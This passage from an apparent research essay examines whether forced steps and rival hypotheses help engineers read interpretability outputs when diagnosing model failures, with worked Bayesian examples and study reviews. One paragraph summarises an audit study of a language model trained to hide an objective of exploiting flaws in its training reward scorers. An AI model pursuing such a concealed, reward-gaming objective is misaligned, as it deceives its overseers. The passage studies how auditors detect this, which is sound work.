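In one experiment, Eftekharizadeh patched activity from the stage at which a model answered into the stage at which it explained the answer. This shifted the model's next-word predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale. Patching in activity from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. Almost all of the effect would have appeared whichever option the expert had named, so the size of the first shift was no evidence that the explanation drew on the expert's claim.

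The conclusion can depend on the choice of control. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found an internal direction that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Erasing it affected the explanation stage more than erasing random directions of similar geometry. The preset rule also required a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels to reproduce reliably less than half of the effect, but it reproduced 61 to 76%. A fourth model passed the rule on one type of intervention, but the edits there were roughly 3 to 12 times larger than in the controls, which could explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed control as "not established" and doesn't conclude that the expert had no influence on the explanations, since the influence may have taken an untested route.

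### The refund case worked through

The invented refund case can now have numbers, which are invented as well. The engineer considers three hypotheses, exactly one of which is true:

- **A:** the "fraud" feature drives the refusals, whatever the system prompt contains.
- **B:** the changed system prompt drives them. If it does so by switching the feature on, that still counts as B, since the prompt is what needs repair.
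- **C:** the servers are sending refund requests to the wrong model version.

Before looking at any output, the engineer gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. The monitoring tool then shows that the feature is active. The probability of this under A is high, say 0.9. But people who want their money back often write about disputed charges, so the feature would probably be active under B and C too, say with a probability of 0.8 for each.

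Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.45, 0.24 and 0.16. Dividing these by their total, 0.85, gives about 0.53, 0.28 and 0.19.

Next the engineer restores the old system prompt, and the refusals end. The engineer gives this result a probability of 0.9 under B, which predicts it. Under A it would take a coincidence, such as a change in the kind of customer writing in that hour, so the engineer gives it 0.1. Under C it gets 0.2, because releasing a prompt restarts the service, and a restart might correct the routing.

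| | A: feature | B: prompt | C: wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the feature is active | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After seeing the active feature | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Chance that the old prompt ends the refusals | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| After restoring the old prompt | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

The active feature raised the odds of A over B only from 1.67 to 1.88, because its likelihood ratio was 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The test had a ratio of 0.1/0.9 and cut the odds to about 0.21. If the engineer had restored the prompt without ever opening the monitoring tool, the final probabilities would have been 0.14, 0.75 and 0.11, almost the same as with the tool.

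The test also helps an engineer who starts out much too confident in A. With starting probabilities of 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08, seeing the active feature raises A to 0.82, and the result of restoring the prompt then lowers it to 0.42 and puts B at 0.50. This doesn't settle the cause, but it should be enough to keep anyone from retraining the model to be less suspicious.

Switching the feature off would have been a worse first test, even though it acts directly on the suspected cause. The refusals would be likely to stop under A, say with probability 0.9, but they could easily stop under B too, say with probability 0.6, because the new prompt may work through the feature. If they did stop, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5 in favour of A. Ablation can show that the feature lies on the path to a refusal, but it can't show what changed last week, which the engineer also needs to know.

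Restoring the old prompt is also an imperfect test, because it restarts the service. Eftekharizadeh's rule suggests first releasing the current prompt again, unchanged, as a control. If the refusals then stop, the restart ended them and the wording of the prompt was probably not the cause. The server logs should also record which model version handled each refused request, so the engineer can check C directly without touching the model.

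## Whether the effects carry over to engineers diagnosing a failure

In the refund case, one well-chosen test did far more than the monitoring tool to identify the cause. It is an open question whether a forced step would get working engineers to run such a test. None of the trials described so far tested forcing functions or rival hypotheses on engineers reading interpretability outputs after a failure. The closest studies of practitioners did not require participants to judge first, wait for an answer or name another cause. A direct trial may still exist in the literature on human-computer interaction, software engineering or machine learning. Without one, the argument has to start from how practitioners read these outputs when no such step is required.

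### Data scientists and the spike at 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person had the data, the model and one of two interpretability tools. One tool plots a generalised additive model (GAM), which makes a prediction by adding up a separate curve for each input. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The researchers set up six problems that other data scientists had described in interviews. For one, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a clumsy way of filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at 38.

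Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing. Ten of the 11 doubted that the model would work on present-day data, and eight saw that explanations of 20 misclassified people were not enough to show how to improve it. Only four questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

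Another participant did run a test, a comparison of averages, and was fully confident once the result matched the SHAP chart. But the test used the same altered data as the chart, so the two would have matched whether those high earners really were 38 or someone had filled in the number. The test's likelihood ratio for those two hypotheses was about 1, yet it would have met a failure report's requirement if that requirement was only for "a test". A third participant said that "without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me".

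The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they voiced no more suspicions about the model or the tool, and they rated the model about as ready for release. Across all the groups, about two-thirds of the ratings were favourable. Only 5.6% of the participants could accurately say what the score meant on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart.

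People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to release the model, which is some reason to expect engineers to be more cautious than crowd workers. But the correlations with experience were weak (−0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model), and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The survey also had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether the charts made anyone's judgement worse.

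### The same questions with and without tools

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024) made that comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners, who had worked with machine learning for 40 months on average. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model, such as why the model had misclassified a particular person. One group had an ordinary notebook and had to find or write code for most of the explanations they wanted. Two groups had ready-made charts, and two had interactive dashboards.

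| Group | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Reported effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook (25 people) | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts (24) | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts (25) | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard (22) | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool (23) | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The four groups with tools did hardly better than chance. Each question had five options and the researchers counted two as correct, so random clicking would score 40%. Kaur and colleagues attribute the low scores to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough, but their data don't distinguish this from guessing. Three of the five options were plausible, and people with tools chose one of these 60% of the time, the same rate as random clicking. Some participants may have hurried through for the $25 gift card. People in a hurry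 might also have been more likely to give up on the version that needed code, which would inflate the scores of the group without tools.

Taken at face value, the experiment is the best sign so far that practitioners benefit from having to work for an explanation. The ordinary notebook resembled the forcing design in which people must click to see the AI's answer. But effort in general didn't help. People with the dashboards reported at least as much effort as people with the notebook, and many complained about the work of navigating the interface.

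The What-If Tool also let people edit a person's details and see the new prediction, so they could easily run an intervention test. One of the five questions asked which change would reverse a prediction. Users still scored 42% overall. Engineers who could run a test may not run it, or may run one that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses. This is a reason for a failure report to require a test result and ask what each hypothesis predicted.

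Experience with machine learning didn't protect people from drawing wrong conclusions in this experiment. In an exploratory analysis, accurate answers were associated with lower confidence, more scepticism and a lower opinion of the tool's usability. Experience may help more with reading a chart accurately, which the 2020 survey measured, than with drawing the right conclusions from it, which the 2024 experiment measured.

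### Looking for faults that researchers planted

Two experiments led by Julius Adebayo are closer to the engineer's job because some of the models had known faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling image classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

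A healthy model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with three kinds of heat map. A model that had learned from wrong labels received 1, 2 and 1, but participants based those ratings overwhelmingly on its predictions, not the maps. A model that relied on the background of the photograph received 2, 2 and 3, so with the third kind of map its median rating matched the healthy model's. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model. An engineer diagnosing a failure already has the kind of wrong predictions these participants relied on, but those predictions show only that the model is broken, not why.

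Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether it helps to tell people what to look for. They trained image models to rely on a signal that had no real connection to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model had previously put in other classes:

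spurious score = share of those images that the model then moves to the class linked with the signal.

The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and healthy if it was below 0.1 for every signal. In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned a random group about possible false signals. Without the warning, participants could not detect the fault with any of the three kinds of explanation. With it, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only from concept activation, and only for visible signals. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so the user needs a hypothesis to use it.

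The experiment warned people about a possible cause, which is much like giving an engineer a rival hypothesis, so it is the closest test of that remedy with model explanations. Heat maps remained uninformative even when people knew which signals to look for, which suggests that a rival hypothesis is of little use unless the tool can test it. In separate measurements, heat maps sometimes indicated that a healthy model relied on a signal it did not use. An engineer who uses the same heat maps to check a rival hypothesis may therefore find support for it even if it is false.

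In the most realistic exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know this investigated the model for worrying behaviour, and three found the objective. Those three could inspect the model's internals and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts. Skilled people with time and access can evidently find a planted cause. But four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered, and the exercise didn't compare ways of making the teams consider rival hypotheses.

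Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) tested a simpler, related task in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. A judge had to decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, with the help of up to five of the model's most important autoencoder features. One or two features did not improve the judge's accuracy, and five raised it by about four percentage points. However, the judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, prompted to stand in for people. Its score is weak evidence of how an engineer would perform when working to a deadline and already favouring one theory.

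Studies that recruit people with technical training are often very small. The user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had six debugging sessions, in which computer science graduate students marked the concepts that a model should not rely on.

Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) studied wrong explanations without any readers. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, they had language models explain the actions of a program that adjusts electricity generation to German demand. When they fed the program false readings, none of the 30 explanations pointed out an anomaly. When the program moved generation in the wrong direction, each of three language models justified the move in 80% to 95% of 20 cases. However, the prompt had asked why the program chose the move, which invites a justification.

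Raval and colleagues did not test whether an operator would believe these explanations, but they suggest that even ten participants would be informative. Ten people could show whether the problem exists, but not how common it is. If five of the ten believed the explanations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 76%.

### Debugging with a list of possible causes

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) had 20 developers debug programs and record their hypotheses. The developers formed about two hypotheses per defect, and having the right one early strongly predicted success. Showing developers where the fault was in the code did not make them more successful, but giving them a list of potential hypotheses made them about six times as likely to succeed.

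Many interpretability outputs resemble a fault location. A heat map over a label, or an active feature called "fraud", shows the engineer where to look without identifying the cause. If the comparison holds, a list of common causes of failure might help an engineer more than a better heat map. The factor of six is a rough estimate, because it comes from 20 people. The list also needs to contain the right cause, as the experiment with checklists for medical students showed.

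The finding is less encouraging for a form that asks engineers to come up with a rival hypothesis themselves. Someone who would think of two hypotheses anyway can fill it in with no extra thought, and both may be wrong. The form might still make engineers consider the second cause earlier. If they write down both causes at the start, they can look for a test that distinguishes them, whereas an engineer who considers the second only after the first has failed may already have retrained the model.

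Professional developers respond to debiasing in at least one task. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, ran experiments with 410 developers in companies, who estimated their own productivity after seeing a high or low figure. This anchor shifted the estimates of developers without training by 1.19 standard deviations, and those of developers who had attended a workshop about biases by 0.72. The workshop removed about two-fifths of the effect, mostly among developers who saw the high figure. But estimating one's productivity is a quick task with no cause to find, so the result doesn't show that training would help developers diagnose a failure.

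### Six differences between the experiments and the job

An engineer's investigation differs from a typical forcing experiment in ways that push in opposite directions.

| Most forcing experiments | Diagnosing a failure | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Many quick choices | One long inquiry | Favours |
| Known right answer | No answer key | Weakens |
| Lay workers | Experts | Mixed |
| Fixed options | Open-ended causes | Weakens |
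| No chance to test | Intervention tests | Favours, if engineers run useful ones |
| Bonus pay | Deadline and blame | Mixed |

Ten minutes spent on a rival hypothesis would hardly lengthen a two-day investigation, but the forced step may come too late to help. In the experiments, it comes within a minute or so of the problem, whereas an engineer filling in a box in a failure report may already have spent two days on the labels. Nobody has compared a prompt at the first interpretability output with one at the end, but the early prompt should work better, because the engineer will have put less work into one explanation.

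The effects carry over less well to engineers because they have no answer key. They can't see a mistake in a heat map the way people in the meal experiment could see one on the plate, and they may never find out that they were wrong. For example, if the depot happens to replace its camera in the week the retrained model goes live, the failures stop, and the engineer credits the label explanation and would then trust the next explanation more.

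An engineer who knows the depots can think of a rival hypothesis, such as a camera, that a crowd worker couldn't, so the unaided judgement that a forcing function protects should be better than a crowd worker's. But people who are expert at building models can't necessarily read the output of an interpretability tool, as the survey of data scientists showed. Experts also have their own views to defend, like the psychologists in the triage study, so making them commit to a judgement first could increase underreliance.

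Finding the right explanation after rejecting a wrong one is harder when the possible causes are open-ended. Even with forcing, nearly half of the participants who rejected the AI's wrong ingredient chose another wrong one, although the right one was on a list in front of them. An engineer who rejects the labels has no such list. Forcing should therefore improve the final diagnosis by less than it reduces acceptance of the wrong explanation. A list of causes from the company's past failures would narrow this gap, though it might also make it harder to think of causes that aren't on it.

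The strongest reason for optimism is that engineers can run tests, and the framework of Guo and colleagues can quantify how much a test helps. It defines the value of a signal as how much seeing it improves the best possible decision. The parcel engineer, for example, is 80% sure that the labels are at fault and gives the camera 20%. With no further evidence, the best choice is to fix the labels, which is right 80% of the time. Heat maps that would be bright over the labels whether the labels or the camera were at fault leave that figure at 80%, so their value is zero.

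Brightening the photographs has two possible outcomes. With the earlier invented probabilities, the model sorts most of the brightened photographs correctly 5% of the time if the labels are to blame and 80% of the time if the camera is. An engineer who blames the camera after that outcome, and the labels otherwise, is right with probability

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.92.

The test adds 12 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated only from a case and the model's prediction can't improve an ideal reasoner's decision, because it adds no information to them. It can only help real people use the information they already have. Running the model on a changed photograph produces new evidence, but participants in most forcing experiments couldn't do this.

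Working conditions could make engineers more or less likely to accept a wrong explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers in the maze experiments when a correct answer paid more, and a failed repair has far worse consequences for an engineer than a missed bonus. Deadlines have the opposite effect, since people with a timer in the second alien experiment followed the AI's wrong advice more often. The effect of blame is harder to predict, and none of these experiments varied it. Blame might make engineers check more, or it might make them prefer an explanation they can defend to a manager. Some of the data scientists in 2020 trusted their tool because it was popular, and one reasoned that a public tool "must be doing something right". An engineer who attributes a failure to the labels can attach a heat map from a well-known tool to the report, while one who suspects the camera has only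 a hunch until the test is done.

### A trial with planted faults

A direct trial would need failures whose causes the researchers know. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) proposes showing people a model's mistakes with or without an explanation, asking why the model made them, and comparing their answers with causes that researchers agreed on beforehand. But the researchers could accept a plausible but wrong cause, as the parcel engineer did. Planting the fault would avoid this because they would already know the cause.

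In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative film review containing the word "movie" from a model's training data, so that the model learned to treat the word as praise. The remaining reviews still read naturally, so nobody could spot the fault by reading a few. On test reviews that contained the word, the model's accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the level of guessing, which confirmed that it had learned the false rule.

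To test this with engineers, the researchers could plant a fault like the dark photographs and check it with the spurious score. They would pick failures where the tool's output points to something else, such as the labels, and confirm that changing the labels makes no difference. The trial would also need failures where the output points to the true cause, to measure how many right explanations engineers reject, because otherwise a forced step that made them distrust every explanation would look like a success.

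All the engineers would have the same model, the same tool and the means to run the model on changed inputs. Half would file an ordinary failure report. The others could not close theirs until they had named a rival cause, described a test that would give different results under the two causes, and entered the result. The main measure would be how often engineers accepted the wrong explanation. Researchers who didn't know which report form each engineer had used would also score whether the final diagnosis named the planted cause. Davis and colleagues also recommend a group without the explanation, which would show whether the tool helped.

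Idahl and colleagues warn that many studies show people only the cases that contain the fault, which makes explanations look more useful than they are. Fewer than 3.3% of their reviews contained the planted fault, so someone who read 20 at random would have about an even chance of seeing it. An engineer called in after a failure does start from failing cases, but would need ordinary ones for comparison. A realistic trial would leave the engineer to choose them.

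The hardest part is the number of people. Suppose the forced step worked as well on engineers as it did in the meal experiment, where acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power), each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.64 × 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.52] / (0.64 − 0.48)² ≈ 147

independent judgements. If the true fall were half as large, from 64% to 56%, each group would need about 585. With 25 people per group, roughly the size of those in the 2024 experiment with practitioners, a trial could reliably detect only a collapse from 64% to about 27%.

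Buçinca and colleagues could recruit hundreds of crowd workers cheaply for a short task. Few engineers know how to read interpretability outputs, and a realistic diagnosis takes hours. Having each engineer diagnose several failures helps less than it seems to, because someone who accepts one wrong explanation is likely to accept the next. If ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, and each person makes *m* judgements, then

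engineers per group = 147 × [1 + (*m* − 1)·ρ] / *m*.

The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 and two hours per failure, both of which are guesses.

| Failures per engineer | Engineers per group | Total engineers | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 294 | 588 |
| 3 | 79 | 158 | 948 |
| 6 | 62 | 124 | 1,488 |
| 12 | 53 | 106 | 2,544 |

Even if each engineer diagnosed an unlimited number of failures, the trial would need about 44 engineers per group (147 × 0.3). These figures count only the failures with a wrong explanation, so adding an equal number with a correct one would double the hours. The trial would also need varied failures, because an effect found on three planted faults might depend on those three.

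The study would need fewer engineers if each worked on some failures with the forced step and some without, because each engineer's own results could then be compared. But the step may have a lasting effect, as the timer did in the alien puzzles. An engineer who has just had to name three rival hypotheses may keep looking for them. Putting the ordinary reports first would avoid this, but the effect of the step could not then be separated from the effect of practice.

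Collecting more data from each engineer would be a better way to run the trial with fewer engineers. They could give a probability for each cause before and after reading each output, and the software could log every test they ran. These data could show whether a forced step led to more useful tests, even if the trial was too small to detect better diagnoses.

A company could also randomly assign the two report forms to its real failures, so that engineers would face real deadlines and blame. But at one failure a week, collecting 294 would take more than five and a half years, and for many of them nobody would establish the true cause.
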